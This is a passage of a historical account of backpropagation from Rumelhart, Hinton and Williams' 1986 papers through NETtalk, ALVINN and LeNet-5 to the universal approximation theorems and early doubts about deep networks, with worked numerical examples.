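Rumelhart became interested in neural networks at a conference in June 1979 and decided to spend five years finding out what they could do. He, Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland planned six months of daily meetings to review the literature. The project grew into the book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, usually called PDP.

Rumelhart had read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* and wanted a general way to train the hidden units needed to compute exclusive-or. He knew Rosenblatt had tried sending errors backward, but thought Rosenblatt had no principled way to do it. He started instead from Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer, which the San Diego group called the delta rule.

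By Rumelhart's account, the trick was to pretend that the units were linear, work out the derivatives, and then put in sigmoids. In a network of linear units, a hidden unit affects an output in proportion to the weight between them. If the weight is 2 and the output's error signal is 1, the hidden unit's error signal is 2. But linear hidden units don't expand what a network can compute, because a layer that doubles its input followed by one that triples it does the same as a single layer that multiplies by six.

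A sigmoid avoids this problem. Over a very small range it is almost a straight line, so the linear derivation still works if one multiplies by the unit's slope. With a slope of 0.25, the error signal of 2 becomes 0.5, as in the earlier network with three weights. Rumelhart had extended the delta rule to hidden units and called the result the "generalized delta rule". He seems to have recognized only afterwards that it was ordinary gradient descent.

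### Hinton's objections and the Boltzmann machine

Hinton at first argued that the method would fail. He took one argument from Rosenblatt's book, that hidden units that start out identical stay identical, although random starting weights avoid this. He then said that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, so the method was hardly worth investigating.

Hinton did try backpropagation, on the rather obscure question of whether a network relearns material unusually fast after learning something else has disturbed its weights. The backpropagation network did not, and Hinton concluded that backpropagation was not very interesting. He later called this one of the "crazy inferences" that people make.

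Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on the other units. He and Sejnowski found a learning rule for it that adjusts each weight using only the activity of the two units it connects, which seemed closer to how a brain might learn. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he withdrew as an author of the PDP book because he thought Boltzmann machines were the future and backpropagation was "a silly idea".

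Rumelhart was not promoting backpropagation much either. At a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, he had slides ready on two methods, backpropagation and competitive learning, and chose to talk about competitive learning. When he and McClelland modelled how people form the past tense of verbs, they designed the input features by hand so that the model would not need hidden units.

Sejnowski was quicker to see the advantage. After Rumelhart showed him the method in 1983, he ran it alongside the Boltzmann machine and found it about ten times faster, and more accurate if he let it run longer. This is a recollection rather than a published benchmark, but sampling noise is a good reason to expect such a difference. A Boltzmann machine changes each weight according to how often two units are on together under two conditions, and it has to estimate both frequencies by sampling. If the true frequencies are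 52 and 50 per cent, and each estimate may be off by 2 points, the measured difference can be anywhere from −2 to 6 points, so the weight may move the wrong way. Backpropagation calculates the derivative directly, so it avoids this noise.

Hinton spent more than a year trying to make Boltzmann machines work better. Some of them learned a task well and then got worse with further training. He eventually realized that their weights had grown so large that the networks no longer settled into the equilibrium that the learning rule assumed. Around 1984 he went back to backpropagation to compare the two methods. He asked his students at Carnegie Mellon University to program it, but they all refused, objecting that real neurons cannot send each other real numbers. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

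Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams issued *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* as a technical report in September 1985. Its cover form lists the period of the work as March to September of that year. A version of the report was added late to the PDP book, which came out in 1986. *Nature* received the shorter paper on 1 May 1986 and published it on 9 October.

### The update rule of 1986

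In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues added a term called momentum to gradient descent. Writing Δw(t) for the change in a weight after sweep t through the training examples, the rule is

Δw(t) = −ε × ∂E/∂w(t) + α × Δw(t − 1)

where ε is the learning rate and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous change carries over. They often used 0.9 for α.

Momentum helps when the error surface has a long, narrow valley that slopes gently along its length. Plain gradient descent tends to bounce from side to side while making little progress along the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an α of 0.9, a gradient that stays at 1 produces steps of −0.1, −0.19, −0.271 and so on, approaching −1. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the steps settle at a size of only about 0.05. The weights therefore speed up along the valley and bounce less across it.

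The starting weights were small random numbers, between −0.3 and 0.3 in the symmetry experiment. This answered the objection that Hinton had taken from Rosenblatt. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack later trained networks from many random starting points and found that the size of the starting weights had a very significant effect on learning.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged that methods using second derivatives would need fewer sweeps through the training data. They preferred their rule because it was simple and updating each weight required only information available at its own connection, so parallel hardware could easily carry it out. They also said the procedure was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

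### What the hidden units learned

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave a longer account in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, now a chapter of the PDP book. It contains many more experiments than the *Nature* paper. The table gives a typical run for each task. The symmetry and family-tree runs are from *Nature*.

| Task | Hidden units | Training examples | Sweeps | Examples held out |
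|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 4 | 558 | 0 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 16 | 2,825 | 0 |
| Mirror symmetry of six inputs | 2 | 64 | 1,425 | 0 |
| Adding two-digit binary numbers | 3 | 16 | 3,020 | 0 |
| Completing sequences | 30 | 20 | 260 | 5 |
| Family trees | 30 | 100 | 1,500 | 4 |

Most of these experiments trained the network on every possible case, so they could show that backpropagation finds a solution and what the solution looks like, but not whether the network would handle cases outside its training set.

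In one run on exclusive-or, the network's hidden unit learned to detect when neither input was on, whereas people usually design that unit to detect when both are on. The output unit was on by default. The hidden unit switched it off when neither input was on, and direct connections from the inputs switched it off when both were on. The learning procedure had produced a useful hidden unit without anyone specifying what it should detect.

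Parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on, is a harder version of the same problem. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so the most similar input patterns always have different answers. In the run with four inputs, the number of active hidden units came to equal the number of inputs that were off. For example, the first hidden unit could switch on if at least one input is off, the second if at least two are off, and so on. If their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1, their contributions add up to 1 when an odd number of inputs are off and 0 when an even number are off. This sum gives the correct answer because, with four inputs, the number that are off is odd exactly when the number that are on is odd.

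Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had not thought of this solution before they saw it. The solution is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem that computing parity requires at least one hidden unit to receive all the inputs. In this network every hidden unit did, and backpropagation found suitable weights for them.

### The encoder and mirror symmetry

The encoder has eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. One input is on at a time, and the network has to switch on the matching output. All the information must pass through the three hidden units, so the network has to give each input its own code. Three units that are either on or off have eight combinations, one for each input.

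This was the first task Hinton tried after his weekend of programming. He knew what the solution looked like in a Boltzmann machine, but when he inspected the new network's weights, they did not have that structure. He was about to conclude that backpropagation was not much good when he looked at the error and saw that it was zero.

An example in the PDP chapter explains how this could happen. The network used only four of the eight on-or-off combinations of its hidden units. For the other four inputs, it used codes in which one hidden unit took a value of about 0.5, such as 0.5, 0, 0 for the first input. Sigmoid units can take such values, unlike the units of a Boltzmann machine. The experiment showed that backpropagation could find an efficient code, and that a person looking for one particular code could miss it.

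In the symmetry task, the network has to decide whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up separate contributions does not help. To the authors' surprise, two hidden units were always enough. In the published solution, the weights into one of them were

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The weights into the other hidden unit were almost the same, with the signs reversed. When the pattern was symmetrical, inputs at matching positions cancelled, so both hidden units received a total of 0 from the inputs. Their negative biases kept them off, and the output unit stayed on.

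An asymmetrical pattern cannot cancel because of the sizes of the weights, which are roughly in the ratio 4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4. The three inputs on the left can be on or off in eight ways, each giving a different total, from −1 to 6. Only the mirror image on the right has a total that exactly cancels the left one. Any other pattern gives one hidden unit a positive total and the other a negative one. The unit with the positive total switches on and turns off the output.

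This is a complete solution for six inputs. But the network had seen all 64 patterns in training, so the experiment does not show that it could learn symmetry from a sample of them.

In another task, the network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and at any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a patch of three by three squares. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams forced all the hidden units to use the same weights, so that whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in 1980. Different runs produced different solutions. In one, hidden units detected the end of the T sticking out. In another, each unit switched off when part of a letter covered its patch. The T, being less compact, switched off 21 units and the C only 20, which was enough to tell them apart.

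### Twenty-four people and four new facts

Two of the experiments did test new cases. In the simpler one, each of the 25 sequences had two letters followed by four digits. The first letter determined the first two digits, and the second letter determined the other two, so "EA" led to 1312 and "AB" to 1223. The network received the letters one at a time and had to store them while it produced the digits in order.

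To complete sequences, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a recurrent network with backpropagation through time, the procedure that Werbos had worked out for household spending. After training on 20 sequences, the network completed four of the other five correctly. With different starting weights, it got all five right.

The family-tree experiment was the most important one in the *Nature* paper. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made up two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. They described the families in 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer", using twelve relationships. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to identify the right relative, or both where there were two.

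Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate that Colin was English, or young, or related to anyone. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, then a layer of six, then 24 output units, one for each person. To make the result easier to interpret, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large.

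After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, some of the six hidden units for people had clear meanings. One mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network got all four remaining facts right.

These features explain how the network could do so. A person's uncle belongs to the generation above theirs, so the network could apply what it had learned about generations to combinations it had never seen. Because most of the hidden units ignored nationality, learning a fact about an English person also helped the network with the Italian in the same position in the family tree.

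The experiment is strong evidence that backpropagation can discover useful properties that are not explicit in its input, but weak evidence about how reliably such a network handles new facts. A network that was right only half the time would still have a one in sixteen chance of getting all four test cases right. The task also suited the method unusually well, because Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had given the two families identical structures.

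Hinton now describes this network as a tiny language model, because it predicts the last term of a three-term statement from the first two. He told Mitchell that there were 112 facts, with 104 for training and eight for testing. The published figures are 104 facts, with 100 for training and four for testing. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the remembered dates from the early 1980s with some care.

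### How often the networks got stuck

Hinton's second objection was that gradient descent would get stuck. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had no proof that their networks would find a good solution, and relied on experience.

In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, the network got stuck only twice, both times with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. In those runs it gave the right answer for two of the four patterns and 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, for the other two, and further training did not help. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that the network learned faster with more hidden units. The average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

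Binary addition was much less reliable. Two hidden units are enough to add a pair of two-digit binary numbers if each computes a carry. The network needs the carry from the right-hand column before it can finish the next column. In the network tested, only one of the two hidden units could pass its result to the other. About half the time, the wrong unit learned to compute the right-hand carry, because that column is easier and the network learned it first, and the carry could not reach the unit that needed it. Such a network got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it gave 4.

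Adding a third hidden unit solved the problem every time. In their *Nature* paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported that they had met poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections provide ways around the barriers that trap a smaller network.

In the PDP chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge". They were partly right, since Minsky and Papert had guessed in 1969 that networks with several trainable layers would lead nowhere, and the chapter's experiments were good evidence against that. But Minsky and Papert had also hoped for either a theorem about learning in such networks or a deep reason why none existed, and the chapter contains neither. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that they had not yet tried the method on many complex problems, and that small networks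 sometimes found solutions that failed on new cases. When Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988, they replied that backpropagation was just one way to compute a gradient and had the usual weaknesses of gradient descent.

### David Parker and Yann LeCun

Two other people were working on the same problem. David Parker, who had worked at Stanford, developed the method with guidance from Bernard Widrow and published *Learning-Logic* as an MIT technical report in February 1985, seven months before the San Diego report. *Learning-Logic* (Parker, 1985) presented the method both as a theory of the cerebral cortex and as a way to build electronic circuits that learn.

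Each of Parker's cells adjusts its weights to minimize its squared error over its recent history. Doing this well requires tracking how the cell's inputs vary together, so a cell with 100 weights needs roughly 100², or 10,000, circuit elements. The generalized delta rule is much simpler, since it needs only one error signal per unit and one input value per weight. Parker expected his method's extra computation to make learning more reliable.

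To connect the cells, Parker used Lagrange multipliers, which control engineers had used to derive costates. He wanted each cell to change as little as possible when the network learned something new, so that the network would keep its old knowledge for longer. The derivation required two types of cell, function cells and error cells, which he identified with pyramidal and stellate neurons in the cortex. He predicted that cells of one kind should have little or no ability to make the other kind fire.

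Parker may have had the idea as early as Rumelhart did. Parker (1982), a Stanford invention report, is titled *Learning logic*, but the title does not establish that the report contained backpropagation. Hinton thinks Parker found the method after the San Diego group did but before they published it.

Yann LeCun, who then spelled his name Le Cun, presented his version of backpropagation in French at the Cognitiva conference in Paris in June 1985. *Learning Process in an Asymmetric Threshold Network* (Le Cun, 1986) followed with an account in English. In an asymmetric network, the connection from one unit to another need not have the same weight as the connection back, as it must in a Boltzmann machine. LeCun started from threshold units, and his procedure passed back a target state for each hidden unit instead of a derivative. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore described it as a "roughly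 similar" scheme, but said that Parker had independently derived a generalization like their own.

Parker and LeCun both published before the San Diego group, so the group was not the first to rediscover backpropagation even in the 1980s, unless one accepts the date of 1982, which rests on memory. But few psychologists or computer scientists were likely to see Parker's report, which came from a centre for research in economics and management, or LeCun's first paper, which was in French.

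### What the 1986 papers cited

The *Nature* paper has only four references: Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, LeCun's 1985 paper and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's own PDP chapter. It also mentions a personal communication from Parker. The chapter discusses Widrow and Hoff's rule and Parker's report as well. Neither text mentions Kelley, Bryson, Linnainmaa, Amari or Werbos.

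Rumelhart explained in 1993 that he and his coauthors "didn't know there were any" precursors, though he added that perhaps they should have searched harder. He accepted that there had been at least three independent discoveries, and named the control literature of the 1960s and Amari. He thought the earlier researchers had not done much with the idea, while his own group had realized what it was good for.

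This explanation is believable. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams credited both rivals they knew about, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to appear to be the only inventors. A psychologist would also have had trouble finding the older work, which was in books on flight control, papers on rounding errors and a thesis on political forecasting. Rumelhart's claim about use is less fair to Werbos, who had put the method into working software by 1974, but it is right about hidden units, since none of the earlier publications contained experiments like the encoder or the family trees.

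### Why this version spread

The family tree example seems to have got the paper into *Nature*. Hinton says he guessed that Stuart Sutherland, a well-known British psychologist, would be one of the referees, and went to see him to explain the work at length. Sutherland was impressed that people could interpret the numbers the network had learned for a word. Hinton also says that a referee later confirmed to him that this example had been decisive.

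Another reason the example appealed to psychologists was that it connected two views of concepts. Some psychologists thought of a concept as a bundle of features, while many researchers in artificial intelligence defined it by its relations to other concepts. The network was given only relations, learned features from them, and used those features to infer new relations. Earlier authors had presented the backward calculation as a tool for engineers or statisticians, but this example applied it to a question that cognitive scientists were already debating.

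These readers could learn the algorithm before the *Nature* paper appeared in October 1986. The technical report had come out a year earlier, and the PDP book gave them the equations and many small examples that they could reproduce. In September 1986, Charles Anderson (1986) completed a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts that compared the new algorithm with several other ways of training hidden units. By the middle of 1987, backpropagation was the most popular method for training multilayer networks.

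Even critics such as Papert noticed the change. In *One AI or Many?*, he recalled a meeting in late 1985 to plan a journal issue about artificial intelligence. When the issue came out in 1988, a surprising number of contributors had chosen to write about connectionism, the study of thinking as the work of many simple connected units.

Computers had also become fast enough for a single researcher to try the method. Hinton's machine in 1986 performed fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations per second. The family-tree network had about 600 weights and was trained on 100 facts 1,500 times each, which comes to roughly 500 million operations, or about an hour and a half at that speed. Estimating the same gradients by changing the weights one at a time would have taken more than a week. People with less money could experiment too. Parker offered a $20 program for the IBM personal computer, though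 the machine needed an extra chip for arithmetic.

Hinton told Mitchell that the group was now so excited that they thought they could "solve everything" with enough training data. He and David Plaut soon trained a network to distinguish noisy patterns that resembled speech sounds, and it learned its own filters for doing so. They also found that the speed of learning depended strongly on the shape of the error surface.

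## Speech, driving and handwriting, 1986 to 1998

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had mostly tested backpropagation on small invented problems, and usually trained their networks on every possible case. That is impossible with speech, camera images or handwriting. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, and real data also contain noise and wrong labels. Between 1986 and 1998, four projects tried backpropagation on problems closer to everyday use. The last, on handwriting, produced several networks, two of which are in the table.

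| System | Task | Hidden layers | Adjustable weights | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | Turning English spelling into speech sounds | 1 | 18,629 | 1,024 words |
| Time-delay network | Telling three consonants apart | 2 | 521 | About 800 consonants |
| ALVINN | Steering a van | 1 | About 36,700 | 1,200 road images |
| Postal-code reader | Reading digits | 4 | 2,578 | 9,840 digits |
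| LeNet-5 | Reading digits | 6 | About 60,000 | 60,000 digits |

### NETtalk

English spelling has both rules and exceptions. The letter a is long in "gave" and "brave" but short in "have". *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described a network that had to learn both the rules and the exceptions from examples.

NETtalk received seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. The neighbouring letters often determine that sound, since a c is usually soft before an e and hard before an a. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, for the letters, punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Most of the outputs described how a speaker makes the sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and the others marked stress and syllable boundaries. The program chose the speech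 sound whose description best matched the outputs.

The training text was a transcript of a child's conversation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg sent the network's output to a speech synthesizer so people could hear it learn. At first it babbled, because it used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. After ten passes through the text, the speech was understandable. After 50 passes, the network got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and 78 per cent on the next 439 words from the same child. These scores count single sounds, so the share of correct words was lower. If a network gets 90 per cent of sounds right and its mistakes are independent, it pronounces about half of six-letter words correctly.

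To find out what the hidden units contributed, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained other versions on the 1,000 most common English words. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent of the sounds right, while one with 120 reached 98 per cent. Both figures are for the training words, so they show that hidden units helped the network learn exceptions, but not that they helped it pronounce new words. The larger network then got 77 per cent right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90 per cent after five training passes through it.

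Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that the network was too small to have memorized the dictionary. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight did little harm, so they estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. The 80-unit network's weights would then fit into about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took nearly two million.

They also examined the hidden units' average response to each pairing of a letter with a sound. The responses fell into separate groups for vowels and consonants. Three networks with different starting weights ended with completely different weights but almost the same grouping. The grouping is weaker evidence of discovery than the family-tree experiment of 1986, because NETtalk's targets already described sounds in phonetic terms that distinguish vowels from consonants.

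Commercial speech systems of the time used a table of irregular words together with hand-written rules. Sejnowski and Rosenberg showed that NETtalk could learn much of what people had otherwise written by hand in a few days of training. They did not score it against a commercial system, so their results do not show that it was better.

### A time-delay network for consonants

Speech recognition has the added difficulty that a sound may come slightly earlier or later than expected. A network with separate weights for each moment has to learn to recognize the same sound again at every position. Waibel, Hanazawa, Hinton and colleagues avoided this by using the same weights at every position in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989).

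Their network was built to identify whether a short piece of Japanese speech contained a B, a D or a G. The input covered 150 milliseconds in 15 steps, with 16 numbers at each step for the energy in different frequency bands. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer took in three steps at a time, or 48 numbers, and was applied at 13 positions along the recording. The second hidden layer had one unit for each consonant, which took in five steps of the first layer's output at a time and was applied at nine positions. Each output unit then combined the evidence for its consonant from all nine positions.

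This arrangement is called weight sharing. Each first-layer unit has 49 weights, including its bias, so the eight units have 392. They use these weights at 13 positions, which makes 5,096 connections. The whole network has 6,233 connections but only 521 different weights.

Backpropagation needs only a small change to train a network with shared weights. The program calculates a derivative for each connection as if its weight were independent, then adds the derivatives of all the connections that share a weight. This sum is the true gradient, as it was for the control setting that several stages of a flight shared. Waibel and colleagues divided the sum by the number of positions and used the average.

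Three professional announcers each read 5,240 words for the recordings. Waibel and colleagues trained a separate network for each speaker on half of the words and tested it on the other half. The networks identified 98.5 per cent of 1,946 test consonants correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent for the best hidden Markov model the group had built. Hidden Markov models, the leading method of the time, treat speech as a chain of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities.

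The error rate fell from 6.3 to 1.5 per cent, a large difference. However, each method represented the sound differently, and Waibel and colleagues cautioned that they could not tell how much of the difference this explained. The task was also narrow, covering only three consonants from familiar speakers, in recordings where people had marked the start of the vowel by hand. Training the network took several days on a four-processor supercomputer, while training the Markov model took about an hour on an ordinary machine.

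The hidden units had learned features that phoneticians already considered important. One responded when the second formant, a band of strong frequencies that depends on the shape of the mouth, fell from about 1,600 hertz. Another switched off at the start of the vowel. The training targets specified only the consonant, so these units are better evidence of learned features than NETtalk's distinction between vowels and consonants.

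### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used backpropagation to steer a converted Chevrolet van. His paper *ALVINN* describes the network, which received a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range finder's image of 8 by 32. One more input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. All 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right and one output for the brightness of the road.

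The target values were spread over nine neighbouring outputs, falling from 1 in the middle to 0.1 at the edges, rather than marking a single correct direction. An answer that was slightly off therefore counted as less wrong than one far away.

Collecting enough photographs of roads in different conditions would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial ones. After 40 passes through 1,200 of these images, the network came within two steering units of the right answer on about 90 per cent of new artificial images. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

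ALVINN had about 30 weights for every training image, though each image also supplied 46 target values. A network with that many weights might have memorized the images and failed on any others. The drive was evidence against this, but it was a limited test, on a single path in good weather.

Another group at Carnegie Mellon had a hand-built vision system that drove the same course about as accurately and twice as fast, though on a faster computer. ALVINN took less time to develop. Pomerleau reported that training took half an hour, whereas the hand-built system had taken many months of programming and adjustment. The half hour does not include writing the program that drew the roads.

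The training images determined which features the network learned. When all the roads had the same width, typical hidden units responded to whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road, and other units detected the opposite edge. At a fork, the network might favour both directions and make the steering swing back and forth. According to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a later version learned from a human driver's steering in under five minutes and handled unpaved, single-lane and multilane roads.

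### Fukushima's architecture and LeCun's training

Handwritten digits pose the same problem as speech, but in two dimensions, because a stroke may appear a little higher, lower or to one side. Kunihiko Fukushima had already designed a network for this problem, the neocognitron, in 1980. He based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual system, where some cells respond to a line at a particular place and others to the same line anywhere in a larger area. The network alternated layers that detect features with layers that make the features' exact position matter less.

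Yann LeCun, by then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used an arrangement similar to Fukushima's but trained it by backpropagation. Fukushima's network had learned its features without labels, so nothing adjusted them to reduce errors in the final answer. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that no procedure such as backpropagation "was available then". However, control engineers had published the backward calculation in the early 1960s.

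LeCun's networks are called convolutional, after the mathematical name for sliding one set of weights across an input. Suppose a detector with weights −1 and 1 slides along a row of points with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Its outputs are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, which mark where the bright part begins and ends. If the bright part moves one place to the right, the outputs move with it and become 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, so the network does not have to learn the edge again in its new position. In an image, the outputs of one such detector form a grid called a feature map.

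*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first postal-code reader. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a successor with about a quarter as many weights. Its first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, or 2,304 units in all. Each unit took input from a five-by-five patch of the image, which had been enlarged to 28 by 28 pixels with a blank margin. The table counts the weights, including biases, that such a layer would need.

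| First layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit looks at the whole image | 2,304 × 785 | 1,808,640 |
| Every unit looks at its own patch | 2,304 × 26 | 59,904 |
| All units in a map also share their weights | 4 × 26 | 104 |

Connecting each unit to only a patch of the image removes about 97 per cent of the weights, and sharing weights removes nearly all of the rest. The purpose of sharing is to leave fewer weights to learn from the training examples. It reduces the arithmetic very little, because the computer still has to calculate all 59,904 connections. Three-quarters of this network's 2,578 weights were in the last layer, the only fully connected one.

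The handwritten digits came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and some printed digits were used too. After three days of training, the network misread 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, for which the rate was about 4.6 per cent. Roughly half of the errors occurred because an earlier program had separated the digits badly, and another quarter because the labels were wrong.

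A post office can send doubtful cases to a person. When the network rejected the 9 per cent of handwritten digits it classified with the least confidence, its error rate on the rest was 1 per cent. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test digits to choose the rejection rule. Le Cun and colleagues considered their results state of the art, but gave no scores for other methods.

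### The comparison of 1998

In a 1998 paper, LeCun and his co-authors reported the scores of many methods on MNIST, a set they had assembled of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits. The first layer of their main network, LeNet-5, had six feature maps, with 122,304 connections but only 156 weights.

| Method | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, with no hidden units | 12% |
| Comparison with the most similar training images | 5.0% |
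| One hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 4.5% |
| Two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units | 2.95% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 to 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted images added in training | 0.8% |
| Best modified support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined | 0.7% |

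The network with 300 hidden units had about four times as many weights as LeNet-5 and made about five times as many errors, so convolution was clearly a better use of weights. The best version of the support vector machine, a competing method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, was effectively as accurate as LeNet-5, given that LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these error rates at about 0.1 percentage points. But LeNet-5 needed far less computation to recognize a digit.

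The ordinary networks also did better than one might expect. A network with 1,000 hidden units had about 795,000 weights and only 60,000 training images, yet it classified more than 95 per cent of new digits correctly. The 1998 paper calls this "somewhat of a mystery" and suggests that small starting weights keep the sigmoid units in the nearly linear part of their range, so the network at first behaves like a much simpler one and becomes more complex as it trains.

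LeNet-5 was also used in a commercial cheque reader. Other parts of the system found the amount on the cheque, proposed ways of dividing it into characters and selected the most plausible valid amount. Banks considered such a machine worthwhile if it could read half of all cheques with under 1 per cent errors and leave the others to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82 per cent correctly, misread 1 per cent and rejected 17 per cent. The previous system had read 68 per cent correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement partly to a larger network with more training data and partly to the rest of the system.

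NCR sold the cheque reader, and banks in the United States used it from June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the system's workload as millions of cheques per month in one place and millions per day in others. By either figure, a network trained by backpropagation was doing routine commercial work on a large scale.

LeNet-5 learned its feature detectors, but its designers had built a good deal of knowledge into its connections. They assumed that nearby points belong together, that a useful feature may appear anywhere, and that its exact position matters little. These assumptions suit images but not every kind of data.

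### Whether one hidden layer is enough

In 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the trio of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published the universal approximation theorems, which concern what a network with a single hidden layer can represent. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and choose any tolerance greater than zero. Then there is some finite number N of sigmoid hidden units, with suitable weights, for which

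a₁ × sigmoid(z₁) + a₂ × sigmoid(z₂) + … + aₙ × sigmoid(zₙ), with n = N,

differs from the function by less than the tolerance everywhere in the region. Each z is a hidden unit's total input, including its bias, and each a is its weight to a linear output unit.

A case with one input shows why this is plausible. If a sigmoid unit has a very large incoming weight, its output is almost a step, and the bias determines where the step occurs. Nine steps of height 0.1, added to a constant of 0.05, make a staircase that stays within about 0.05 of the curve x² between 0 and 1. The staircase needs 99 steps to stay within about 0.005.

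The theorems do not limit how large N may have to be. Dividing the range of each pixel in a 16 by 16 image into ten intervals and treating each combination separately would give 10²⁵⁶ combinations. Other choices of weights may need far fewer units, but the theorems do not guarantee it. They also do not show whether gradient descent can find the weights, or whether a network that fits its training examples will be right about new ones.

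Even so, the theorems gave people an argument against deep networks. If one hidden layer could represent any continuous function, more layers seemed to make training harder for no benefit. Similar reasoning had influenced designs before 1989. Waibel and colleagues justified using three layers, counting the output, by citing Richard Lippmann's demonstration that three could form any boundary between classes. But a network that could represent a function with enough units may still learn it poorly with the units and examples available.

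The experiments gave some support for using a second hidden layer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared two NETtalk networks with about the same number of weights. After training on the 1,000 common words, the one with two hidden layers got 80 per cent of the dictionary's sounds right, against 77 per cent for the one with a single layer, which is about 13 per cent fewer errors. On MNIST, adding a second layer of 100 units to the network with 300 hidden units cut the error rate by about 35 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.05 per cent, while increasing the number of weights by only about 12 per cent. Widening the single layer to 1,000 units more than tripled the number of weights but cut the error rate only to 4.5 per cent. LeCun and colleagues mentioned the theorem in the same passage as this result, and noted that others had also found two hidden layers better in practice.

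The densely connected networks in these comparisons, where every unit receives input from the whole layer before it, had at most two hidden layers. The postal-code reader and LeNet-5 were deeper, but in most of their layers the units shared weights and received input from only a small patch of the layer before. Their success therefore didn't show whether backpropagation could train a network with many densely connected layers.

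## Vanishing gradients and the doubts about deep networks, 1988 to 2005

According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), experiments had suggested by the late 1980s that backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers. Critics blamed gradient descent itself. In 1991 a student in Munich traced the problem more specifically to the error signal, which usually shrinks on its way back through the network. Meanwhile, many researchers turned to other methods, which were easier to train and had a better-developed theory.

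### Minsky and Papert's second edition

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. They felt that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself (Liu, 2023, *Reading Perceptrons*). Minsky later compared the book to the Necronomicon, the book of magic in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, because it was "often cited but never read".

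In the epilogue, they argued that backpropagation was only hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking small steps that improve the result. They warned that it could get stuck in a local minimum, and that success on small problems did not show it would work on large ones.

They were right that backpropagation was hill-climbing. Testing each weight separately is also hill-climbing, but backpropagation finds the same direction with far less computation.

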